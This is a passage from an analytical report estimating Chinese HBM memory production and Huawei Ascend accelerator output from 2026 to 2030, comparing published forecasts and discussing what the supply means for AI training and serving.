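The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the partial dies around the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 415 dies of 150 square millimetres. But CXMT's DDR5 is about a fifth less dense than SK Hynix's DDR4. If CXMT's HBM is less dense by the same proportion, each die covers 186 square millimetres and a wafer holds about 330. The example uses 370 dies, roughly midway between the two, which gives nearly the same memory per wafer as the 560 dies of 2 GB in the earlier example.

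### Why year-end capacity overstates the year

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to process 30,000 HBM wafers per month at the end of 2026. CXMT began the year at about 5,000 per month. If capacity grows steadily, it will average 17,500 per month, and CXMT will start 210,000 wafers over the year.

Many of those wafers were started too late to become accelerators in 2026. Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to pass through the DRAM factory, stacking, testing and packaging, so a wafer started in August 2026 becomes an accelerator in January 2027. The accelerators finished in 2026 come from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when its HBM lines had much less capacity. If capacity grew steadily from zero at the start of 2025 to 5,000 wafers per month at the end of that year, CXMT started about 106,000 wafers in those 12 months, 20,000 in 2025 and 86,000 in 2026.

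The two corrections together divide the 2026 figure by 3.4. Epoch AI reports that the same corrections divide its estimate by four, which implies about 90,000 wafers. The two factors probably differ because little is known about the first few months. If CXMT made no usable HBM in 2025, the factor of 3.4 would rise to 4.2.

| Step | Input | Result for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | August 2025 to July 2026 | 106,000 |
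| DRAM dies printed | 370 per wafer | 39.2 million |
| Dies that work | 35% | 13.7 million |
| Stacks begun | 8 dies each | 1.7 million |
| Stacks that work | 70% | 1.2 million |
| Accelerators begun | 4 stacks each | 300,000 |
| Accelerators that work | 80% | 240,000 |

The result happens to match Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000, but it covers all of CXMT's customers and leaves out XMC. If Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, as Epoch AI assumes, plus the extra tenth from XMC, Huawei would have enough for 204,000 accelerators in this example, 15% fewer than Epoch AI estimates.

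The gap is wider per wafer. With the fourfold cut, Epoch AI's figure is about 3.1 accelerators per wafer, compared with 2.3 in the example. Epoch AI probably assumes somewhat better yields or smaller dies.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI measures computing output in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed by the H100's, except for the Ascend 910C, which doesn't support the 8-bit format, so it compares the two chips' 16-bit speeds instead. Either type of Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 H100-equivalents, and a 910C as about 0.8. The table's last column is based on these ratios.

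| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile, plus an allowance for 2025 smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

By the same measure, Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is at most 6%.

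The 910C provides nearly two-fifths of the computing output, and Huawei can't repeat that in 2027 once the old HBM2E is gone. The 950PR provides slightly more, but measuring in H100-equivalents overstates its contribution, because a 950PR counts the same as a 950DT, which can read its memory 2.5 times as fast. By total memory bandwidth, the 950PRs, 910Cs and 950DTs each contribute about a third, even though there are more than twice as many 950PRs as 950DTs.

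The figure of 750,000 for the 950PR is Huawei's reported shipment plan, not a calculation from memory supply. Epoch AI notes that its total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. But half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's plan, so the match tests only the other half.

Huawei's plans are also an imperfect guide to how many accelerators it can finish. ComSoc Techblog reports that the company's internal projections for 2025 and 2026 include dies already in inventory and its own estimates of yield. Huawei can turn those processor dies into accelerators only if it has memory to package with them.

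### How the rival forecasts compare

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so even the low end of that range requires that packaging ruin none. With an 80% packaging yield, 2 million stacks would be enough for 200,000.

In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula forecast 600,000 chips from 7 million "dies", but the arithmetic works only if they meant stacks. At the yields assumed for CXMT, 7 million 8-high HBM3 stacks would require about 410,000 wafers, or 34,000 per month throughout the year. Wang and colleagues don't expect CXMT to reach 30,000 per month until December. The formula gives a similar total, about 6.8 million stacks, if CXMT runs at its year-end rate for all 12 months and XMC adds a tenth. Grunewald and Akula don't show their working and call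 their estimate highly uncertain, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

The next table converts each forecast to the same units, assuming 16 GB per HBM3 stack, 2 GB per HBM3 die and an 80% packaging yield. The Epoch AI row adds back the quarter of CXMT's output that goes to companies other than Huawei.

| Forecast | Chinese HBM in 2026, million GB | Enough for this many 96 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|
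| Patel and colleagues | 32 | 270,000 |
| Grunewald and Akula, if they meant stacks | 112 | 930,000 |
| Grunewald and Akula, if they meant dies | 14 | 120,000 |
| Epoch AI | 37 | 310,000 |
| Worked example, with XMC | 32 | 260,000 |

Three of the five rows agree closely, but they aren't independent estimates. Epoch AI and the worked example both use wafer figures from Wang and colleagues, and the worked example also uses their yields. Patel and colleagues wrote for the same firm as Wang and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, nine months earlier. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, all three rows are wrong in the same direction.

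Patel and colleagues also predicted that China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 if smuggling stopped. By Epoch AI's count, the number of Ascends with HBM falls slightly, from about 800,000 to 750,000, even with some smuggling. The total nearly doubles only because of the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models and for large-scale inference. They didn't foresee that Huawei would use it in half of its 2026 output.

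They also expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. Even without the 950PRs, Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 is 450,000 to 500,000 accelerators higher than theirs, mostly because it includes 430,000 910Cs that depend on the stockpile and the allowance for 2025 smuggling. They were right that CXMT could probably make HBM3E in 2026, though only in small quantities. They underestimated CXMT's ordinary production, forecasting a total of 257,000 wafers per month for 2026, while Wang and colleagues put it at 265,000 before the year began.

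### What CXMT's late start does to the 2026 figures

Given the five-month lag from wafer start to finished accelerator, CXMT's HBM counts towards 2026 only if the wafers were started by the end of July. But CXMT's HBM3 supply was still unsteady in June, and Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* described its HBM3E output at the end of August as small. Reuters expected limited production late in the year, but most of those stacks can't be in finished accelerators before 2027.

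If CXMT's usable HBM output is running six months behind the assumed schedule, the number of wafers behind each year's accelerators changes as follows:

| Accelerators finished in | Wafers, on schedule | Wafers, six months late | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 106,000 | 36,000 | 66% |
| 2027 | 385,000 | 235,000 | 39% |
| 2028 | 726,000 | 536,000 | 26% |

A six-month delay is a reasonable guess, because CXMT had planned to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026 and was only preparing for limited production of HBM3E near the end. For Huawei, the delay reduces the 2026 figure from 204,000 accelerators to 69,000. Even 69,000 may be too high, because it would require about 400,000 working stacks from CXMT, which was producing "small quantities" in August.

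The 950DT's schedule raises similar doubts. Huawei planned to release it in the fourth quarter. To make all 320,000 of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate in one quarter, Huawei would have to produce about 107,000 a month, twice the rate at which it made 910Cs in 2025. Epoch AI expects mass production to begin in the second half. Starting in July would lower the required rate to 53,000 a month, but Huawei would have needed to reach that rate immediately. No public source says how many 950DTs have shipped.

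We can't infer CXMT's HBM sales from its total revenue, because a few hundred million dollars would hardly show. At $15 per GB, the 1.2 million stacks in the worked example would bring in about $430 million, and CXMT's revenue was $17.8 billion in the third quarter alone. Zhang quotes CXMT's chief executive attributing that quarter's growth to more capacity, faster ramp-up at its factories and higher DRAM prices.

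Huawei has acknowledged a shortage of capacity, though not specifically of HBM. In September, its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said the company could barely meet demand inside China, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Huawei also reduced the size of its planned Ascend 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. An expert cited in the report blamed limited production capacity and HBM supply. But the reduction could also reflect the difficulty of networking more than 15,000 chips, and Huawei could use the same total number of chips in more, smaller systems.

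Replacing Epoch AI's 240,000 accelerators with 69,000 lowers Huawei's total for 2026 from 1.5 million to about 1.3 million. The accelerators' combined computing power falls by 10%, to about 790,000 H100-equivalents, because little of it depended on Chinese HBM. The delay matters more for 2027, when the stockpile can no longer cover the shortfall.

### From 2026 to 2028

Epoch AI's projection to 2028 counts only accelerators with HBM from CXMT and XMC, and leaves out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR. In this projection, Huawei's output rises from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's. Measured by memory bandwidth, it rises from 300,000 H100-equivalents to 2.8 million, or 3.2% of Nvidia's.

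The projection assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba make more of their own chips. The table combines those shares with the wafer schedule above, without the six-month delay, and keeps yields and dies per wafer at the levels in the worked example.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers behind the year's accelerators | 106,000 | 385,000 | 726,000 |
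| CXMT's HBM, million GB | 29 | 105 | 197 |
| Huawei's share of it | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Huawei's HBM including XMC's, million GB | 24 | 84 | 148 |
| Other companies' HBM, million GB | 7 | 31 | 69 |

The number of accelerators the memory supply can support depends on how much memory each one has. The Ascend 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, will have 288 GB and 9.6 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). It will have three times the memory of the smaller 950DT and twice the arithmetic speed. Compared with the 144 GB version of the 950DT, it will have twice the memory and twice the speed, so switching from that version to the 960DT would change the number of packages Huawei has to assemble but not the arithmetic speed per gigabyte of HBM.

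Epoch AI expects the 960 to be Huawei's main chip in 2028. Each one counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the projection is for just under a million accelerators with about 280 million GB of HBM. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggling ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB, which puts the domestic supply at about 270 million GB or more.

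At the yields in the worked example, Huawei's 148 million GB would support about 410,000 960DTs after packaging losses, less than half of Epoch AI's projection. The rest has to come from better production. Epoch AI expects yields to improve by 2028 but doesn't say by how much in its main text.

Each wafer would have to supply about 520 GB of memory in finished accelerators, compared with 220 GB in the worked example. If packaging yield stays at 80% and the dies don't get denser, the combined yield of the dies and stacks has to rise from 25% to about 58%. SK Hynix reportedly gets around 70%. CXMT could plausibly reach 58% in two years, particularly if its newer G5 process also makes the dies smaller. But if CXMT is still six months behind schedule, the required yield rises to 79%, which is higher than SK Hynix's. Epoch AI's 2028 figure would then also depend on denser dies, better packaging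 or extra wafers.

The accelerators with HBM that Huawei makes in 2027 could provide less total computing power than those it makes in 2026. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate includes about 500,000 H100-equivalents from accelerators with HBM, two-thirds of them from 910Cs. At unchanged yields, Huawei's 84 million GB of HBM in 2027 would support about 235,000 H100-equivalents if it makes 960DTs, or 350,000 if it keeps making 96 GB 950DTs. A six-month delay would reduce these figures to about 140,000 and 220,000.

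Better yields or more smuggled memory could prevent the drop. Mujtaba expected CXMT's HBM3 delay to force companies such as Huawei to rely on outside suppliers or postpone their next chips. Huawei has instead brought the 960DT's launch forward but has told some customers to find their own memory for it, Stan reported. The early launch is therefore poor evidence that Huawei has secured enough Chinese HBM.

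### What is left for Cambricon, Alibaba and the others

Cambricon's next chip, the 690, reportedly has 196 GB of HBM3. At an 80% packaging yield, the HBM that Huawei leaves for other companies would be enough for about 29,000 690s in 2026, 130,000 in 2027 and 280,000 in 2028. Cambricon alone shipped about 116,000 accelerators in 2025, and it has to share this supply with Alibaba, Baidu, Biren and several smaller companies.

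The figure for 2026 is probably too high, because Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head will not use CXMT's HBM3E in products before 2027. Huawei may therefore have received more than 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, but the total may have been much smaller.

If Cambricon and T-Head split the leftover supply equally in 2027, each would have enough for about 64,000 chips with 196 GB of memory each, or roughly half the number Cambricon shipped in 2025. Custom memory could make the supply harder to reallocate. If CXMT builds stacks with a special interface for Huawei, it can't sell them to Cambricon when Huawei orders fewer than expected.

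For companies other than Huawei, stockpiled foreign memory may matter more than CXMT's output for now. If 20% of the foreign stockpile went to these companies, they received 2.6 million stacks, or about 42 million GB, which is more than their estimated share of CXMT's output for 2026 and 2027 combined. Nobody has published how much of that memory they have left.

Cambricon has been building up supplies of some kind. 可 (2026), in *明年芯片出货超100万颗？*, reports that the company's inventory reached 11.7 billion yuan at the end of September, up from 4.9 billion nine months earlier. That is more than the 9.5 billion yuan it earned in revenue over the same nine months. Its advance payments to suppliers also quadrupled, to 3 billion yuan. Cambricon wrote down its inventory by about 500 million yuan, mainly because stockpiled raw materials were getting old. Those materials could include HBM, but the accounts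 described in the article don't break them down.

Cambricon still has supply problems despite the stockpile. According to Popa, its third-quarter revenue rose 13.5% from the previous quarter but missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

Investors had nevertheless been discussing a rumour that Cambricon would ship more than a million chips in 2027. At 196 GB per chip and an 80% packaging yield, a million chips would need 245 million GB of HBM, more than twice CXMT's output for that year in the table above. Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, told investors in October that the company had never given anyone that figure, and he declined to provide shipment numbers for the 690. To ship a million chips, Cambricon would need either a very large amount of foreign memory or much less HBM in each chip.

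*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, June 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI server chips. A shortage of HBM would favour the companies with the largest stocks and the most influence over CXMT. Huawei has both, while Alibaba at least owns part of CXMT.

### Which assumption matters most?

The next table shows how many 950DTs Huawei could make in 2026 from Chinese HBM as the inputs to the worked example are changed one at a time. With no changes, the total is 204,000 950DTs.

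| Input | Low case | Result | High case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Six months late | 69,000 | Year-end rate all year | 693,000 |
| Die yield | 25% | 146,000 | 50% | 291,000 |
| CXMT's year-end capacity | 15,000 wafers | 145,000 | 60,000 wafers | 322,000 |
| Stacking yield | 60% | 175,000 | 85% | 248,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's output | 60% | 168,000 | 90% | 240,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 330 | 182,000 | 415 | 229,000 |
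| Packaging yield | 70% | 178,000 | 87% | 222,000 |

Timing makes by far the largest difference in 2026. The high case is unrealistic, but it shows how wrong a forecast can be if it multiplies a December production rate by 12. The low case is close to what the autumn reports suggest.

Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) repeats the earlier press claim of 60,000 HBM wafers per month. Even if CXMT reached that level in December, doubling its year-end capacity, Huawei's 2026 output would rise by only 58%, because much of the extra capacity would arrive after July.

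Small errors in the other inputs can also compound because the formula multiplies them. The low cases for dies per wafer and all three yields together give 97,000 accelerators, and the high cases give 431,000. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel, but a factory that has trouble making dies may well have trouble stacking them too.

The number of accelerators also depends on the choice of chip. If Huawei put 144 GB in every 950DT, the same HBM would support 136,000 accelerators instead of 204,000, even if 12-high stacks yielded as well as 8-high ones.

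By 2028, yield matters more than timing. A six-month delay would reduce Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM that year by about a quarter, while raising the combined yield of dies and stacks from 25% to SK Hynix's 70% would nearly triple that supply. Huawei could make about 300,000 960DTs in 2028 with a six-month delay and unchanged yields, or almost 1.2 million from the same production lines with no delay and SK Hynix's yields.

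## What could the supply support by 2030, and will memory still be the limit?

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes accelerators in 2030 with the combined computing power of 12 million to 18 million H100s, up from just under 1 million in 2028. To do this, China would need about 18 times the HBM capacity it is likely to have at the end of 2026, well beyond most forecasts. Memory would probably still limit Huawei's output in 2030 if the expansion were smaller. If the full expansion succeeded, SMIC might not be able to make enough processor dies to use all that memory.

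### The optimistic case

Epoch AI assumes that factories in China will start 2 million DRAM wafers per month at the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers per month, compared with about 33,000 at CXMT and XMC at the end of 2026. Epoch AI calls the calculation far rougher than its forecasts to 2028 and treats the result as one scenario.

It also assumes that Huawei makes only one accelerator model in 2030, the Ascend 980. Huawei hasn't published specifications for it. Epoch AI assumes that peak speed doubles with each generation, which would make the 980 eight times as fast as the 950, and guesses that the chip will have 384 GB of HBM. Each 980 would then count as about four H100-equivalents, so the scenario amounts to 3 million to 4.5 million accelerators.

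Those accelerators would contain 1.2 billion to 1.7 billion GB of HBM, four to six times as much as in Epoch AI's projection for 2028. The rest of the growth in computing power comes from a guess that the unannounced Ascend 980 will have only 96 GB for each H100-equivalent, compared with 288 GB for the Ascend 960. If the 980 were late and Huawei made 960s instead, the same memory would support only 4 million to 6 million H100-equivalents, two-thirds less than in the optimistic case.

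This requires high but not extraordinary yields. If HBM capacity rises steadily from 110,000 wafers per month at the end of 2028 to 600,000 two years later, about 4.5 million wafers would go into the accelerators finished in 2030, allowing for the usual five-month lag. If Huawei gets 65% of the memory, each wafer would have to supply 390 to 590 GB in finished accelerators, compared with 220 GB in the worked example for 2026. Unless the dies become denser, the combined yield of dies and stacks would have to reach 44% to 67%. Epoch AI's 2028 projection requires about 58%, so the main optimistic assumption in the 2030 case is the number of wafers.

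### What smaller expansions would support

The first two rows below simply scale Epoch AI's result in proportion to HBM capacity and are not forecasts. The last column uses the wafer schedule above and keeps yields at the level assumed for 2026.

| HBM wafers per month, end of 2030 | Ascend 980s | H100-equivalents | Ascend 980s if yields don't improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500,000 to 750,000 | 2 to 3 million | 280,000 |
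| 300,000 | 1.5 to 2.25 million | 6 to 9 million | 840,000 |
| 600,000 | 3 to 4.5 million | 12 to 18 million | 1.7 million |

In the lowest case, HBM capacity stops growing after 2028, when Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach 100,000 wafers per month. This could happen if tighter controls cut off CXMT's supply of tools, or if ordinary DRAM stayed more profitable than HBM. The proportional figures are somewhat too low for this case, because factories that had already run at full capacity for two years would produce up to 60% more in 2030 than factories still expanding towards the same level.

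Epoch AI thinks CXMT alone could reasonably reach the middle case. Analysts expect the company's total capacity to triple by 2030, to just over a million wafers per month. If 30% of that went to HBM, it would come to about 300,000 wafers per month. Citrini's forecast of 950,000 gives nearly the same result if HBM takes 32%, the share Epoch AI gets by extending SemiAnalysis's figures.

CXMT's known plans would meet part of the need. Notebookcheck's *China's CXMT makes important brakthrough to produce HBM3E memory chips* describes a roadmap to 600,000 wafers per month once new plants in Shanghai and Hefei are running. If 30% of that capacity went to HBM, it would provide 180,000 wafers per month. Wang and colleagues say the Shanghai site alone could eventually exceed 400,000. *China's CXMT Eyes Second Beijing Fab To Fight Memory Shortage* (Leong, 2026) reports that CXMT was also in early talks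 about funding a second plant in Beijing.

Machines are probably harder for CXMT to get than buildings. Notebookcheck reports that the company finishes cleanrooms in about 12 months, half the usual time. *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026) reports that CXMT plans a sixth large factory but that access to advanced tools limits its expansion. The middle case would require tools for ten times the via-making and die-stacking capacity that CXMT should have at the end of 2026, in addition to the tools for ordinary DRAM.

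Forecasts of CXMT's total capacity have risen, which is some reason to take the middle case seriously. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected 490,000 wafers per month in 2030. Nine months later, Wang and colleagues expected 500,000 by the end of 2028.

The highest case is much harder to believe. China would need DRAM capacity of 2 million wafers per month by the end of 2030. That is more than the combined capacity Wang and colleagues estimate for Samsung (720,000), SK Hynix (595,000) and Micron (385,000) at the end of 2026. It is also 43% more than the 1.4 million estimate for China that Epoch AI cites, which is already well above CXMT's known plans. If CXMT has 500,000 in 2028, it and the other factories in China would have to provide another 1.5 million by the end of 2030. Wang and colleagues expect the world's four largest DRAM makers to add only 395,000 between them in 2028.

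If CXMT is on course for the middle case, its capacity at the end of 2029 could be about halfway between 500,000 wafers per month and Citrini's 950,000. Using 26% of that for HBM would give it about 190,000 HBM wafers per month. About 1.3 million HBM wafers would go into the accelerators finished in 2029, almost twice as many as in 2028. Including XMC's output, Huawei would have enough memory for about 770,000 accelerators with 288 GB each if yields don't change, or 1.8 million at the yields Epoch AI's 2028 projection requires.

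### Why more memory doesn't close the gap with Nvidia

Even 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 would be only 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Another American company, Broadcom, supplies Google with accelerators called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

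Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei into two ratios, one for usable HBM and one for computing power per gigabyte. Multiplying them gives the lead in total computing power. The table shows Nvidia's lead, counting only Huawei accelerators with Chinese HBM. A number below 1 means Huawei is ahead.

| Nvidia's lead in | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
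| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per GB | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's constraint is shifting from memory to chip performance. The memory shortage explains most of Huawei's disadvantage in 2026, but by 2028 the two factors are nearly equal.

This claim is about competitiveness rather than production. If Huawei had more HBM in 2028, it could still finish more accelerators, so memory would still limit its output, but each additional gigabyte would do less to reduce Nvidia's lead.

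Part of the reason is that SMIC's transistors are bigger than TSMC's. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should be only 20% denser. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly also stack two layers of processor circuits, giving it nearly four times as many transistors as the Ascend in the same area.

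The other part is Nvidia's own memory shortage. Its Rubin Ultra chip was first reported to have 1 TB of HBM, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 GB. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB for 2028. With 1 TB and the same arithmetic speed, Rubin Ultra would have less than three times the Ascend 960's computing power per gigabyte. The ninefold lead therefore depends heavily on Nvidia putting less memory in each chip.

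Huawei could do the same. If it halved the memory in each Ascend 960 to 144 GB, it could build twice as many chips and double its output in H100-equivalents. But if it did so by using half as many stacks per chip, the total memory bandwidth across all the chips would stay the same. The extra processors would help with prefill and most training, but much less with decode.

### What if Huawei smuggled ten times as much?

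Epoch AI also considers what would happen if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied. Huawei's output that year would rise from just under 1 million to about 11 million H100-equivalents, which would still be 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI calls smuggling on this scale implausible, and the quantities support that. The scenario requires roughly 2.7 billion GB, or more than 110 million stacks of 24 GB, while the stockpile from before the ban was about 13 million smaller stacks. The smuggled memory would also equal about 90% of Nvidia's supply in 2028. Since Epoch AI assumes Nvidia uses 44% of the world's HBM, around 40% of world production would have to reach Huawei illegally.

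The memory would cost $300 billion to $450 billion at the prices implied by the Shenzhen broker's quote, compared with the $40 billion or more that Epoch AI calculates at $15 per GB.

If Huawei smuggled a more realistic amount, such as as much high-bandwidth memory as it gets from Chinese makers, it could build twice as many accelerators in 2028, but its output would still be only about 2% of Nvidia's.

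### Would SMIC run out of wafers?

Pairing each gigabyte of memory with more computing power requires more processor silicon. Epoch AI warns that this could move the bottleneck from memory to SMIC's production. How close SMIC would come to its limit depends on the size of future chips and on how many of their dies work.

Huawei plans to make the 960 twice as fast as the 950 on the same SMIC process, so the 960 probably needs about four 400-square-millimetre dies where the 950 has two, or the same total area in fewer, larger dies. The 980 would be eight times as fast as the 950. If SMIC's next process is 20% denser and speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors, the 980 would need about 13 dies of that size, or one for every 29 GB of memory, compared with one for every 72 GB in the 960.

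A wafer has room for about 143 dies of this size. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's small phone processors work. At the same density of defects, only 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work. The next table shows how many wafers SMIC would have to process for Huawei's accelerators at yields of 35% and 60%, assuming a 20% loss in packaging.

| Scenario | Accelerators | SMIC wafers per month at 35% yield | At 60% yield |
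|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1 million | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| 2028, tenfold smuggling | 11 million | 91,000 | 53,000 |
| 2030, 100,000 HBM wafers | 500,000 to 750,000 | 14,000 to 21,000 | 8,000 to 12,000 |
| 2030, 300,000 HBM wafers | 1.5 to 2.25 million | 41,000 to 62,000 | 24,000 to 36,000 |
| 2030, 600,000 HBM wafers | 3 to 4.5 million | 83,000 to 124,000 | 49,000 to 73,000 |

Patel and colleagues argue that SMIC has capacity to spare. They estimate SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers per month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call these figures conservative. In their baseline, Ascend chips need at most 20,000 wafers per month. They thought SMIC could make enough dies for about 1 million Ascend 910Cs in 2025, far more than Huawei had the memory to finish.

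They overstate die output when they write that 20,000 wafers per month would yield "millions of Ascend die per month". That many wafers can hold only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even with no defects. Their main conclusion still holds, because at the defect density in Epoch AI's example, 20,000 wafers per month would provide enough dies for about 1.7 million 910Cs a year before packaging losses.

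For 2028, the table supports Patel and colleagues. Huawei would need about a tenth of the capacity they expect SMIC to have in 2027. SMIC's capacity would become a limit only if memory became much more plentiful, as in the smuggling scenario or the highest case for 2030. Either could require most of the 80,000 wafers, or more than that. Huawei also couldn't count on all of SMIC's wafers, because SMIC makes dies for Cambricon as well as phone processors, which Patel and colleagues consider better business for it.

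SMIC will probably have more than 80,000 by 2030, and Huawei may not depend on it alone. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei is building its own factories and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Some reports suggest that these factories could together outproduce SMIC. But SMIC and the memory makers both need immersion lithography machines. If China can't get enough of them, building more DRAM factories could slow the growth of processor production.

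Huawei's plan to stack processor dies, called LogicFolding, wouldn't reduce the number of wafers needed. Stacking fits more transistors into the same footprint, but SMIC still has to make each layer, and more silicon would be lost to defects. The technique is due to reach the Ascend line with the 990 in 2030.

Packaging could become a limit too. At an 80% yield, the highest case would require starting 3.8 million to 5.6 million packages, around four to six times as many as in 2025. Each package would also be much more complicated. A 980 with 13 processor dies and eight memory stacks would have 21 main parts, compared with ten in the 910C. If every part were equally likely to spoil the package, an 80% yield with ten parts would fall to about 63% with 21. Huawei could use fewer, larger dies, but a larger share of them would be defective.

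Memory will therefore probably remain the main limit on the number of accelerators through 2029, and in 2030 unless HBM capacity grows well beyond 300,000 wafers per month. In the middle case, at the lower processor yield, SMIC would need at least half of its expected 2027 capacity, so poor yields could also become a serious problem.

### What this means for training

A single training run needs a small share of this output. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days and gets 35% of their peak speed. The H100's peak at 16-bit precision is 989 trillion operations per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds:

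100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That would take about 200,000 Ascend 950DTs or 100,000 Ascend 960s, equal to about 11% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

Many leading models need less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, adds that the figure covers all stages of training. On the assumptions above, 33,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Even if CXMT's HBM is six months late and its yields don't improve, Huawei's Chinese memory should support about 140,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, enough for four such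 runs at once.

The largest models, however, could require much of the supply. The forum user Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that its next large model will need 1.5 × 10²⁷. A run of that size would occupy 500,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2028.

A Chinese company might also need more computing power than Anthropic to train an equally good model. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, 凤凰网 reports. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so assuming 35% of peak speed may be too optimistic. At 20%, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need 58,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch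 AI.

The chips also have to be in one place, or at least closely connected. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The gap is partly due to how Chinese companies distribute their chips, since a shortage doesn't prevent them from concentrating the ones they have.

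### Serving users and running experiments

Scarce memory probably restricts other work more than it restricts the largest training run. Serving users is mostly decode, and the work grows with the number of users and the length of answers. At the rate MiniMax reported for its M4 model, about 16 users per accelerator, all 320,000 of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate could serve about 5 million people at once. Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek deliberately served its R1 model slowly to save computing power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises a May 2026 analysis which found that worldwide demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

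Chinese companies can also move training abroad more easily than serving. Patel and colleagues say ByteDance trained its Seed models on a US cloud, but they think China won't allow large volumes of its data to leave the country. The US rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 may make training abroad harder, which would increase demand for domestic accelerators.

A single training run can be a small part of an AI company's spending on compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $160 million, less than 2% of that total. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments, failed runs and other models.

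Companies find better algorithms by running experiments. McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement in AI models had come from algorithms, not just more computing power, but that research still required it. A company with few accelerators can have enough for one large run and still fall behind because it tests fewer ideas before starting.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) tries to estimate the size of this effect. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this could make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast if the two labs' models are equally capable. The advantage is smaller than 3.5 times because researchers can't do all their work in parallel. In Parrack's example, research speed rises roughly with the square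 root of computing power, so a lab that lost half its accelerators would do research about 30% more slowly. It could serve about half as many users.

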